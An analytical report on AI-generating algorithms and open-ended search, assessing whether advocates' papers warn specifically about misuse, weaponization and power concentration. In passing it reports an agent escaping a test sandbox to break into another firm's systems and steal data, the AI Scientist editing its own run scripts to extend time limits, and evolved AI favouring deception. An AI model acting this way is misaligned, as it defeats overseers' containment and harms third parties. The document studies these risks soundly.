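# Malicious use, weapons and concentrated power in the writings of AI-generating algorithm advocates

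## What are AI-generating algorithms, and what makes a warning about them specific?

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is an algorithm that learns how to produce general AI, meaning here AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. The computer scientist Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, coined the term. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) urged his field to shift a substantial share of its investment to this approach. He thought it somewhat more likely than the usual approach to reach general AI first, but stressed his uncertainty.

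If such an algorithm worked, a criminal, an army or a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals would want it too. Researchers who promote AI-GAs have written about their dangers more than once, but it is less clear whether anything they have said about these particular dangers is specific to AI-GAs. Judging that requires knowing how the method differs from ordinary AI research.

### Building by hand and building by search

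Most AI research, in Clune's account, follows what he calls the manual path. Researchers discover the components of intelligence one at a time, such as a better form of memory or a better way of directing attention, and someone later combines them. He listed more than fifty candidate components in a table that he called very partial. Combining them looks even harder than finding them, because a component that works well with some parts can fail with others, and the finished machine might contain hundreds of components, many too opaque to debug. The notable attempts that Clune knew of had combined around six to thirteen. He guessed that combining them all would take something like the Apollo programme, an effort poorly suited to a research culture of small teams that publish a few papers a year.

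An AI-GA would use an automated search to discover the components of an AI and fit them together. Clune first argues for this from the history of computer vision. Engineers once wrote vision systems by hand. Later they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they let the algorithm learn the whole system from data, which worked better. Clune expects learning to replace hand design within machine learning as well.

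His other argument is that the approach has already worked once. Darwinian evolution, a very simple procedure, began with the simplest replicators and eventually produced the human mind. This existence proof shows that a process of this kind can yield general intelligence, but not that anyone will ever have enough computers to repeat it. Clune concedes that evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation, but he bets that researchers can work out what made it succeed and so need orders of magnitude less.

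Evolution also illustrates the outer loop, a slow, compute-intensive search that produces learners, much as evolution produced brains. Each learner then learns much faster within its own lifetime. The outer loop can be wasteful because the resulting learner needs very few examples to master something new, such as a disease that has only just appeared, which is Clune's example. The outer loop doesn't have to imitate evolution, however. It could instead use methods that adjust a system's settings step by step to improve its score, and Clune objects to people calling AI-GAs an "evolutionary approach".

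He divides the work into three pillars. In the first, an algorithm searches for a neural network's architecture, meaning which units connect to which. This is the most studied of the three, and by 2019 architectures found this way had beaten human designs on standard image-recognition tests.

The second pillar is to learn the learning algorithm. In one version, the outer loop trains a network on many related tasks until the network can learn through its activity alone. Its connection strengths stay fixed during a task and change only between rounds of the outer loop.

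Clune considers the third pillar, generating the environments in which learners train, the hardest and least explored. Rewarding environments for making their learners more intelligent fails because the reward gives the search no signal to follow. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two researchers who work on open-ended algorithms: nobody could breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests, because every bacterium would score zero. A reward can also steer the search into a dead end that looks like progress. Clune prefers to stop aiming at the goal and let the search keep producing new challenges together with their solutions.

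### POET, a small example

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built a small system of this kind in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. It pairs obstacle courses with simulated two-legged walkers, each controlled by a small neural network. It starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps. It makes slightly altered copies of courses whose walkers do well, adding stumps, gaps or rough ground, and keeps only the copies that are neither too hard nor too easy. It trains each walker on its own course. From time to time, it also tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better there.

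The third step, transferring walkers between courses, is surprisingly important. In one run, the walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle along on its knees, which was good enough there. A copy moved to a new course with small stumps, where it learned to stand and jump after several hundred rounds of training. The program then moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. The kneeling original reached 309 with the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, the system solved none of the hardest class of courses, whose gaps are at least twice as wide and whose ground is at least 4.5 times as rough as in the standard benchmark. Walkers trained from scratch on difficult courses that POET had invented and solved also did badly. They learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle because they lost points for falling.

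POET automates only the third pillar. Its makers chose the structure of the walkers' networks and the training method by hand, and Clune wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet tried to combine all three pillars. POET's courses vary in only a handful of features, so the novelty must eventually run out. The follow-up paper *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledged that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity against optimization. Even with these limits, and with only two-dimensional stick figures to train, each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. This helps explain why computing power comes up in discussions of who could build a full AI-generating algorithm.

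### Open-ended search and self-improving AI

POET is an example of open-ended search, which keeps producing new and varied results instead of converging on one goal. People often conflate open-ended search with AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs), but either can exist without the other. Clune gives the examples of an AI-GA that aims only to pass the Turing Test and would halt once it succeeded, and an algorithm that invents new music forever but never produces general AI.

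A more exact definition comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They imagine an observer who watches a system's products arrive one after another and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the products up to time t, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, some still later product T′ is harder to foresee:

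E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more always helps, so that for any t < t′ < T:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable from what came before. Television static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned that it is random, it offers nothing new. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels is not learnable, since past channels do not help in predicting the next. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is open-ended but can only play Go, so open-endedness by itself does not make a system general.

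Hughes and colleagues also claim that any *superhuman* general intelligence would have to be open-ended. This claim is compatible with Clune's Turing Test machine, which stops at the human level. In practice the two arguments support each other, because Clune doubts that aiming directly at general AI will work and puts his hopes in the open-ended version.

Today's self-improving AI, meaning AI that does research or rewrites code in ways that make it or its successors more capable, descends partly from this work. It also descends from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces how later researchers dropped the proof requirement and relied on testing instead. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent edits its own code, and the system keeps an archive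 of every agent, much as POET keeps old courses available as stepping stones. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets the system change its procedure for making changes, and cites Clune's 2019 paper as an inspiration.

The AI-GA planned in 2019 would bootstrap itself from very little, whereas these agents run on large language models trained on a vast amount of human writing. Clune had expected such hybrids. Researchers disagree about how far they can go. Clune put the chance of self-improving AI within five years at 50 percent in the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the subject, told Schlak that people still choose which code the AI should improve, and that models judge their own results too poorly to keep the self-improvement loop going. POET did not have this second problem, because a simulator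 can measure how well a walker walks.

### Who the advocates are

In this report, an advocate is a researcher who has argued in print for AI-GAs or open-ended search as a route to general AI. Clune qualifies, as do Stanley and Lehman, his co-authors on the POET paper, whose introduction presents open-ended search as a possible way to human-level intelligence. Tim Rocktäschel also qualifies because he is the last-named author of the paper by Hughes and colleagues, all of whom worked at Google DeepMind.

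These advocates are industry insiders. According to his curriculum vitae, Clune led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022, advised DeepMind until 2025, and then advised LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. In January 2026 he co-founded Recursive, a company that Rocktäschel helps to lead. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the firm called self-improving AI driven by open-ended algorithms the "fastest path to superintelligence" in its launch announcement. The investor-backed company's premise, as Pulse 2.0's *Recursive* summarised it, is that growing compute and data replace hand-designed methods, as Clune argued in 2019.

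A warning about misuse could appear in the founding papers or in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), by Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman. It could also appear in later research papers, from *The AI Scientist* (2024), on automating scientific discovery, to *Hyperagents*, or in interviews and company statements. Clune also put his name to two collective documents, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). These are weaker evidence of what an advocate thinks about AI-GAs, since the first has about two dozen authors, most of whom do not work on the method.

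### Three risks, and a fourth to keep apart

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI by a person or group to cause harm. Weaponization is the use of AI as a weapon, in a weapon or to design one, by a state or anyone else. A terrorist who designs a pathogen with AI does both, while an army that puts AI into a lawful air-defence system does only the second. Power concentration occurs when a small group gains lasting control over others because it controls advanced AI. It requires neither a weapon nor a crime, since a firm could gain this control by selling a product that nobody else can make.

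In all of these cases, people get what they wanted from the AI. In loss of control, by contrast, the AI itself acts against its makers' intent. Most of the discussion of danger in Clune's 2019 paper is about loss of control. The same harmful act can result from malicious use or loss of control. Schlak describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which an agent running on two of its models escaped a protected test environment, broke into another AI company's systems and stole data. This was loss of control because the agent escaped a test meant to contain it, but it would have been malicious use if a thief had directed the agent. The two problems need different remedies, since vetting customers does nothing to stop an agent that acts on its own.

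Writers on open-endedness do not always separate misuse from other dangers. Hughes and colleagues mention "dual-use dangers", the risk that a discovery made for good purposes also serves bad ones, and within a few sentences turn to AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Counting every mention of danger as a warning about misuse would therefore greatly overstate the number of such warnings.

### Five tests of a specific warning

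A warning is specific to the degree that it does the following:

1. It names the actor: a kind of person, group or state.
2. It names the harmful act.
3. It shows how a property of this method makes the act easier.
4. It gives a scale or a likelihood.
5. It proposes a remedy.

A warning counts as specific if it passes at least three of these tests, intermediate if it passes two, and generic if it passes one or none.

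The invented sentence "Powerful AI could fall into the wrong hands and do great damage" passes none of these tests. Anyone can agree with it because it doesn't specify whose hands, what damage, or how the damage would happen.

Here is an invented warning that passes all five: "An extortion gang with a few thousand rented processors could give a published environment generator a model of a hospital network, let it evolve increasingly strong defences along with programs that defeat them, and break into fifty hospitals a year without hiring a skilled hacker. Developers should therefore release such generators only to vetted laboratories." This may well be wrong, since the figure of fifty is made up and evolving a working intrusion may be far harder than evolving a walking gait. But a critic can check each part of it, and a developer who believes it knows to restrict who gets the generator.

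The third test matters more than its one point out of five. A warning can name a terrorist group, a pathogen, a death toll and a preventive law, score four out of five, and still apply equally to any capable AI system, no matter how its makers built it. A quick check is to replace "AI-GA" with "AI" and see whether the warning loses any meaning.

The method has properties that could support such a warning. Clune says that an AI-GA can easily absorb whatever computing power becomes available, which would favour the richest builders. He also says that small teams can start work on one right away, which would help nearly everyone else. He offers both as reasons to pursue the approach. Anyone turning either into a warning would have to say who would exploit it, and for what.

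## What did the founding texts say about people misusing the technology?

In the safety and ethics section of his 2019 paper, Clune says that research on AI-GAs is more dangerous than building AI by hand. He describes dangers from the AI itself and dangers to it. He doesn't discuss criminals, armies, or the advantage the builder with the most computers might gain over everyone else.

He first sets aside the question of whether anyone should build general AI at all, which he considers complicated and better handled in articles devoted to it. He refers readers to five works, including a review of the AI safety literature and a chapter on the ethics of AI by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then turns to the issues he considers unique to AI-GAs.

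### Four concerns about AI-GAs

Clune's largest concern is that an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something more intelligent than people. Many AI researchers expect slow and predictable progress, but he thinks AI-GAs could break that pattern. Researchers might run experiments for years and see little of interest, then add a missing ingredient and set off an open-ended process with the same amount of computing power. In a stock science fiction scene, a scientist starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes to find that it has created sentient life. Clune finds this far more conceivable with AI-GAs than on the manual path, and he adds that the scientist may only find out afterwards which experiment had the right ingredients. He thinks this is unlikely to happen soon and expects to see signs of progress first, but he doesn't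 rule out a large, unexpected jump.

An AI produced this way is also less likely to share human values, because its makers control less of what goes into it. Clune's example is a researcher who copies the side of Darwinian evolution that is "red in tooth and claw" and makes simulated creatures compete to survive. If violence, deception and cunning help creatures survive in that world, the search will favour those traits, and the eventual general AI may have them too. This could happen without the researcher intending or even noticing it. AI systems routinely surprise researchers with how they achieve high scores. In one harmless case, some of POET's walkers stopped at obstacles to avoid falling.

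Clune is less sure that opacity sets AI-GAs apart. An AI-GA would probably produce a complex machine that nobody understands. But ordinary neural networks are already very hard to interpret, and larger ones may be so inscrutable that any extra opacity makes no practical difference. He writes that safety depends most on how well people understand the AI around the time it first becomes very powerful. Working out how it functions might take many years longer.

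His remaining concern is that the AI itself might suffer. He sees no good reason to assume that artificial agents will never feel pain or pleasure. He accepts that this question arises however people build AI, but he sees an added risk in AI-GAs. Evolution produced human intelligence through an immense amount of animal suffering, and an algorithm that imitates evolution might inflict the same on simulated creatures. He asks whether researchers should ban such algorithms and leaves the question open.

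As remedies, Clune calls for safety research devoted to AI-GAs. He wants AI-GA researchers to stay in constant contact with safety researchers and ideally to do safety work themselves. Each of them, he writes, must take precautions so that the resulting AI has values aligned with "our own". These measures all rely on a well-meaning builder, and "our own" could mean the values of humanity at large or those of whoever builds the AI. An AI with humanity's values would presumably refuse to help a murderer, while one with its builder's values would help a murderous builder. The difference hardly matters when the worry is an AI that acts against everyone's wishes, but it matters a great deal for malicious use, because a more obedient AI is more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

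### The passages that come closest to misuse

Clune published the paper in May 2019 and added newer research in a February 2020 revision. The revised paper has no passage on malicious users or armed forces. It also doesn't discuss the advantage that whoever has the most computing power could gain by building the technology before rivals.

The discussion of values comes closest to describing a bad actor. If ruthless competition produces general AI faster, or people believe it does, "some organizations or individuals" may have an incentive to build such systems despite the risks.

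Clune is warning about recklessness rather than malice. The people he has in mind want general AI quickly, and they go ahead even though they may know that their method could produce something violent or deceitful. They would gain nothing from that outcome and would presumably be as dismayed by it as anyone else. They are like a haulage firm that skips brake inspections to save time.

The passage does fairly well on the five tests of specificity as a warning about loss of control. It names the harmful act (breeding an AI through violent competition), explains how a property of the method makes the harm more likely, and offers a loose remedy. But it gives no scale or likelihood, and "organizations or individuals" could be anybody. It passes none of the tests as a warning about malicious use, because nobody in it intends harm. So Clune could write specifically about danger when he chose to,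 and he chose to write about AI that escapes its makers' intentions.

Clune comes close to discussing misuse when he remarks that a researcher might create such an unsavoury AI "unintentionally", by not realising what the incentives encourage. He does not say that someone could also do this on purpose. An intelligence service that wanted a deceptive agent, for example, could set up a simulated world that rewards deception and let the search run. Such misuse would be a particular concern for AI-GAs because they generate their own training environments.

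Clune does not warn about misuse in other places where he could have. To show how much a search for novelty can teach, he imagines simulated robots that are rewarded for reaching new places in a model of San Francisco. They would have to learn to climb stairs, take elevators, cross streets and pick locks. He presents lock-picking only as another impressive skill and does not mention that it could be used for burglary. He also describes a "target-task approach", in which someone chooses a skill in advance and an algorithm generates the training environments that teach it. He doubts that this can lead to general AI but thinks it could be practical where the learner has less to learn. It would work just as well for a harmful skill as for a useful one. He expects research on AI-GAs to produce valuable narrow systems long before it produces general AI, so malicious users might not have to wait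 for the runaway process.

Clune says he published because he would rather make AI-GAs and their risks public than leave them as "the secret knowledge of a few experts". The experts would know about AI-GAs without having a working one, and Clune doesn't suggest that they would use their knowledge to control anyone, so the remark isn't a warning about concentrated power. He says that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision after discussing it with him at length, but he doesn't give their reasons. They may have feared misuse, or only that publicity would bring an uncontrollable AI sooner.

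### Possible explanations for the silence

The obvious explanation is that Clune says he will cover only issues unique to AI-GAs. A terrorist could misuse general AI however it was built, so a general warning about terrorists would fall outside that limit. He applies the same limit when he discusses suffering. He sets aside the question of how to recognise pain in a machine, because it doesn't depend on the method, and then asks about the suffering that an evolution-like search might cause.

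Years later, Clune made the same division in his lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. The slides cite the 2024 collective article in *Science*, which he had co-signed, for AI safety as a whole, and his 2019 paper and his 2020 paper with Ecoffet and Lehman for the "unique safety issues" of AI-GAs and open-ended algorithms. A reader looking for his view of misuse in general would therefore start with the collective article.

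This explains why the paper doesn't mention terrorists, but not why it leaves out misuse that depends on how an AI-GA works, such as deliberately breeding a deceptive agent. It also doesn't easily explain why the paper leaves out the first mover, since so much of the paper bears on that subject. Clune writes that AI-GAs will need extraordinary amounts of computation, and that if vastly more became available tomorrow, he would be much more confident that they would beat the manual path. He thinks success could come suddenly, and that small teams can start work right away. Together, these claims suggest that a small team with enough computers could have general AI before anyone outside knew it was close. They also raise the separate question of whether the team's lead would last.

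Jeff Clune treats computing power as a matter of timing, asking when there will be enough of it and whether researchers can make do with the computation "available to us", so he doesn't consider who will own it. When he discusses the manual path, he names DeepMind and OpenAI and suggests that such organisations might have to put everyone on one project, but he doesn't ask which organisations could afford to run an AI-GA.

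Clune doesn't limit his other concerns to problems unique to AI-GAs. He includes opacity while conceding that AI-GAs may be no worse than ordinary networks in practice, and his conclusion says that AI-GAs might make a sudden arrival, or a dangerous AI, *more likely*. An early lead therefore belongs on the list if AI-GAs make one more likely, even if rivals would race to be first on any path to general AI. Whether AI-GAs do so is uncertain, and the section could have discussed it. If many small teams work on the method in the open, several might succeed at about the same time, and a scientist who hasn't noticed that an experiment worked can't take advantage of it.

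Clune probably had access to work on misuse, since he was in touch with people who had written about it at length. In his acknowledgements he thanks Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who both helped write the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and one of the five works he refers readers to on the general ethical question is by Brundage. But he thanks more than a dozen people together for discussions or comments on the manuscript, so the acknowledgements don't show whether anyone brought up misuse.

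A fear of sounding far-fetched doesn't explain much either. Clune says that raising some of his concerns is risky for his career, and he expects many researchers to find them fantastical, but he raises them anyway. He argues that people would start planning even if an asteroid had only a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. Since he was willing to write about simulated creatures in pain, he had little reason to be embarrassed to write about criminals using a powerful tool, which is a much more ordinary idea.

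The subject matter may also explain the omission. People can only misuse a machine they can control, and Clune's main fear is that nobody will be able to control what an AI-GA produces. If he is right, a criminal who built such a system would be harmed by it along with everyone else. This explanation fits the runaway general AI that concerns him most, but not the narrower systems he expects along the way, which people would train for tasks they chose. Clune doesn't make this argument himself, and he gives no reason for the omission except that the paper is limited to unique issues.

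### The 2017 essay on open-endedness

Clune most of all thanks Stanley and Lehman, who had already argued publicly for open-ended search. In *Open-endedness* (2017), Stanley, Lehman and Soros tried to recruit people to what they called a grand challenge that almost nobody had heard of. They asked readers to imagine a program that never stops inventing things such as buildings, cars, medicines, music or perfumes. They presented general AI as one of many possible results.

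The founding texts mention the risks of AI in one passage, and it is hopeful. Safety researchers want to make sure that a powerful AI pursues human values, which means writing those values down in mathematical form. Stanley and colleagues suggest that an open-ended search might be easier because, they write, open-endedness created human values in the first place. Researchers could create an artificial world in which "gentle cooperation naturally flourishes" and let good values evolve there.

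Clune starts from the same fact about evolution but worries that a competitive world would produce an AI with human vices. Evolution supports both views, because it produced kindness and cruelty in the same species. If the environment makes the difference, much depends on who designs it and what they want. Stanley and colleagues consider only a designer who wants cooperation, and Clune considers one who is careless or in a hurry, but neither text considers a designer who wants the vices.

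Some of the uses Stanley and colleagues propose could also serve people with bad intentions. They compare the legal system to an ecology in which lawmakers write rules and other people hunt for loopholes, and they suggest that politicians could use an open-ended system to find the loopholes in advance. Tax evaders could use the same system to find loopholes to exploit. The only weapons they describe an algorithm inventing are in *Galactic Arms Race*, a video game from Stanley's laboratory that keeps generating new particle weapons to suit its players. The game is harmless, but it shows that weapon design was among the first applications of this kind of search.

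Stanley and colleagues also describe the field as easy to enter. They say anyone who can program probably has the necessary skills already, and they direct readers to source code for several systems. They think the eventual algorithm may be simple. A short program would be easy to copy or steal, though running it would still require enough computers. Stanley and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and they don't mention armed forces or first movers.

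The essay passes none of the five tests, but its failure to discuss misuse matters less than Clune's. It came out before the 2018 report on malicious use and was meant to attract newcomers, whereas Clune wrote a section specifically to inform readers about the dangers of his proposal.

### An early response from AI safety

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research edited by Rohin Shah, made Clune's paper a highlight of its 63rd issue. Shah and Yuxi Liu closely restated Clune's concerns that the AI would be hard to understand and so hard to align with human values, that it might surprise its makers, and that the search might create beings that suffer, but they added none about misuse.

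Shah's own comments were about how an AI-GA works. He thought it was a natural way to pursue general AI as computing power grows, but it reminded him of *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a system that runs its own search, possibly for a goal its makers never intended. Safety researchers usually discuss this as an accident, but Shah pointed out that the builders of an AI-GA are trying to create a powerful optimizer inside the system. He regretted that Clune had called for work with safety researchers without proposing ways to reduce the risks. He also suspected that simulated environments rich enough to produce general intelligence would be very hard to make.

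The same issue of the newsletter lists, under AI strategy and policy, a paper by Aviv Ovadya and a colleague on the malicious use of synthetic media, such as faked video. It also lists a podcast about the idea of an AI arms race with China and a post in which Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even gradual progress in AI could lead to a *decisive strategic advantage*, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. None of these entries connects its subject to Clune's proposal. One issue of one newsletter can't represent a whole field, but it does show that safety researchers were already discussing such risks as separate topics, and that at least two of them read Clune's paper as raising an alignment problem.

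In the discussion below the issue, one reader couldn't see how AI-GAs fitted into any current account of how AI might turn out well. Someone who replied was pessimistic about the sudden jump Clune describes but thought gradual progress more likely. They expected the search to keep producing better learning algorithms until one tried to deceive people and failed. "We" would then notice, and either fix the problem, stop using AI-GAs, or limit them to systems that aren't too capable. This plan is reasonable for a cautious laboratory, but it offers no protection against the hurried organisations Clune describes, which might notice the deception and carry on, or against a builder who wanted a deceptive AI from the start.

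## Did later research papers explain how malicious use would work?

Later papers mostly did not explain how malicious use would work. From 2020 onwards the advocates wrote several times about dangerous discoveries, but they said almost nothing about who might want them. The clearest demonstration of how someone could use an automated search to cause harm came from drug discovery, and one later paper on open-endedness cites it without describing it.

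### Safety when the experimenter means well

A year after Clune's paper on AI-GAs, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) tried to connect open-ended search with problems AI safety researchers already studied, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They distinguish three kinds of aim. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter wants. The *explicit incentives* are what the program rewards, which in an open-ended search may be only a guess about what will lead to the ideal objective. Someone who wants intelligence, for example, might reward simulated creatures for surviving and reproducing. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting creatures come to pursue. People evolved hunger because it kept them alive, yet in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

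On this view, safety problems are gaps between the three. Ecoffet and colleagues count safety as part of the ideal objective because they assume that an experimenter who wants to solve a real problem or build general AI probably wants to avoid hurting anyone. That assumption excludes malicious use, because a malicious user's ideal objective is itself harmful.

One experiment they propose could also help such a user. It would train a controller that receives an exact description of the ideal objective and works out which incentives would make an open-ended search satisfy it. They want to learn whether anyone can steer such a search at all. They also point out that breeders can reshape what evolution has produced. Wolves became friendly dogs, and foxes became tame within 30 generations of selection, though people have also bred dogs to fight.

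Ecoffet and colleagues come closest to discussing misuse when they compare two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share all their findings. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and limits what they tell each other. The controlled society would probably make little progress, but the free one might publish discoveries better kept private, such as more effective biological or nuclear weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't say who would use such a discovery, though the reason for keeping it private assumes that someone would.

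Ecoffet and colleagues look to two existing fields for ways to manage this tension. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker before telling the public, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. In biodefence, researchers have to decide which experiments are responsible to conduct and weigh secrecy against a community's need for safety information. Both fields developed these practices because attackers exist, but Ecoffet and colleagues borrow the practices without discussing attackers. They also warn that the lessons may not carry over to computer search. At least one good reason supports that doubt, which is that a scientist can think about a finding before publishing it, while a search program may produce thousands of results that nobody has looked at.

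### Searching without finding the wrong thing

Their most concrete proposal is a benchmark for *selective discovery*, finding desirable things without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. It builds on MAP-Elites, a search method that divides possible results into many categories, called niches, and stores the best result found in each. They would use the version from a 2015 paper by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune, in which a program evolves pictures. Each niche is a type of object, and an image-recognition network scores how strongly a picture resembles it. The program alters a stored picture, scores the new one for every niche, and keeps it in any niche where it beats the stored picture. A picture from one niche is often a good starting point for another.

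The benchmark would give the program two lists of niches. The program would have to find high-scoring pictures for every niche on the desirable list without ever finding one for any niche on the undesirable list. Researchers would influence the search by choosing which stored pictures get to reproduce. Suppose the program should find good pictures of flowers but never a good picture of a spider. It could avoid breeding from anything related to spiders, such as crabs, even if a crab would have been a useful step towards some flower. The benchmark would measure whether such avoidance is possible and how much extra searching it takes to be reasonably sure of it. In an easier variant, a program has to discover as many new robot behaviours as it can without testing one that crashes into a wall.

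A search program normally has to evaluate a candidate to find out what it is, and by then it is too late. Ecoffet and colleagues hope that the relationships between niches will give enough advance warning. Somebody also has to write the undesirable list beforehand, but people run open-ended searches to find things that nobody thought to list. The benchmark does nothing about malicious use, because the operator supplies both lists and could swap them to search for the things the program was meant to avoid.

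The 2020 paper passes two of the five tests, since it describes a harmful act and offers remedies. It names no actor and gives no likelihood. Whether it describes a mechanism is less clear, but in the comparison of the two societies the danger comes from scientists sharing what they find, which isn't a property of the algorithm. The warning therefore rates as intermediate. The paper doesn't cite the 2018 report on malicious use, and the near-term risks it discusses are mostly accidents in which an agent trained in a simulation fails in the real world.

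### Steering a search with a few sentences

Large language models changed how advocates build these systems. An open-ended search can waste unlimited time on trivial variations, such as rearranging silverware. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) addressed this by asking a language model which tasks a person would find interesting. Their program mostly picks tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, and it cuts the chance of picking a boring one by a factor of a thousand. In a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, their agent learned 13 tasks. An agent that chose tasks only by its learning progress learned 2, and one that chose tasks at random learned none.

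In the paper's one-paragraph safety appendix, Zhang and colleagues write that open-ended algorithms are unpredictable and could produce results at odds with human values. They suggest that people or another AI could correct the language model's assessment of what is interesting, making it less likely to select "potentially dangerous tasks". They don't say what those tasks are or whom they endanger, and they end with the hope of preventing unintended consequences. The appendix passes only the test for a remedy, so its warning about misuse is generic.

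One of their experiments is more informative about misuse than the appendix, because a few sentences of ordinary English changed what an agent practised. The researchers gave the agent a list of tasks that included synonyms, such as "collect wood" and "gather wood". The language model rated the synonyms as boring repeats, but the agent had no knowledge of language and had to learn each phrase separately. When the researchers added this fact to the model's written instructions, the model rated the synonyms as interesting, and the agent learned 393 tasks instead of 307.

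OMNI lets a user describe the desired behaviour in words, which would be as convenient for someone who wanted an agent to practise burglary as it is for a researcher. The tasks in this experiment were things like gathering wood and making pickaxes in a simple game, and a language model may refuse to recommend harmful ones. Still, the older systems required a hostile user to design a world that rewarded the right behaviour, which takes skill.

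### What happens when someone reverses the score

Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that an open-ended system's creations could, "without direction", become a source of dual-use dangers. They cite a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues in support but don't explain what it found.

Urbina and colleagues had a program that designed potential drugs, using a scoring system that penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic. They reversed the penalty so that the program favoured toxicity. Within hours it had proposed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods in cancer research, the molecules included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the program predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody made any of them. Urbina and colleagues published the result as a warning and withheld the operational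 details.

The review concludes that the experiment shows how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many candidates it will then produce. The experiment doesn't show that the new molecules are as toxic as predicted, because nobody tested them. It gives even less evidence of how much the program would help an actual attacker, who would still have to make and deliver a substance. The known agents on the list are evidence that the program worked as intended, but an attacker could have learned of them elsewhere.

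Even so, the 2022 result offers the kind of explanation that the advocates' papers lack. The program proposes variations and scores them quickly and automatically, and the operator decides which scores count as good. A hostile operator can misuse the existing search just by changing what it rewards. The result passes the tests for the harmful act, the mechanism and the scale, although the mechanism belongs to drug design and not to AI-GAs.

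The Urbina example also fits badly with the sentence that cites it. Hughes and colleagues attribute the danger to a lack of direction, but Urbina's program became dangerous because people directed it. The program was also not open-ended, since it pursued a fixed goal throughout.

Whether an open-ended search could go wrong in the same way depends on what it uses in place of a score. POET has no single score to reverse, but it does have rules for which obstacle courses to keep, and OMNI uses a language model to choose what is worth learning. A hostile user could change either. The result would be less certain, since according to Hughes and colleagues nobody knows how to direct an open-ended system towards a goal effectively while keeping it open-ended. For now, this unpredictability offers some protection. Such a system would be little use to someone who wants one particular poison, although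 it might suit someone who would accept any of many kinds of damage. Hughes and colleagues want research that makes these systems easier to direct, for safety and usefulness, but it would also weaken that protection.

Their remedies are mainly for a well-meaning developer to apply, such as limiting what a system tries while it learns and penalising side effects. They also want decision-makers to be ready to change the rules quickly when an open-ended system produces something new. That could work against an unwilling developer, but it applies to any surprising invention. Their warning is generic because they name no actor, describe no particular act and give no likelihood, and a reader has to look up the citation to learn what the danger is.

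### The automated researchers

The AI Scientist is a program that uses language models to do machine-learning research. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the code to test it, and writes up the results as a paper. Clune helped develop it with researchers at the company Sakana AI and elsewhere. The team first described it in 2024 and published a newer account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in *Nature*.

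The 2024 paper contains the most vivid warning in any of the advocates' research papers. It says that someone could deliberately use the system for unethical research, and then gives examples of harm. If people asked the system to find interesting new biological materials and connected it to a laboratory run by robots, it might create dangerous viruses or poisons before anyone could step in. If they asked it for interesting new software, it might create malware. The method could lead to these harms because a search for novelty does not in itself exclude a novel poison. But the paper specifies that the virus or poison could appear without the overseer's intent, so its detailed example is an accident, and it gives no details of deliberate misuse. The remedy it proposes, learning to align such systems with human values, also fits accidents better than misuse.

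The laboratory is so far hypothetical. The University of British Columbia's press release *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) says that the system can only do research in computer science, though its makers believe the same technology should work in other fields. In the release, Clune looks forward to communities of AI agents that endlessly build on their own discoveries. *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review*, a news report on the *Nature* paper, lists concerns including "unethical or dangerous experiments", lost jobs and the use of other people's ideas without credit.

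The safeguards protect against the program more than against its user. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, with a fixed time limit on each run. The AI Scientist had permission to change the code of its experiments, but it also changed the scripts that controlled how they ran. When experiments took too long, it sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster. This is a good reason to put limits where the program can't edit them, but such limits don't stop a malicious user, who owns the computer and can remove the sandbox.

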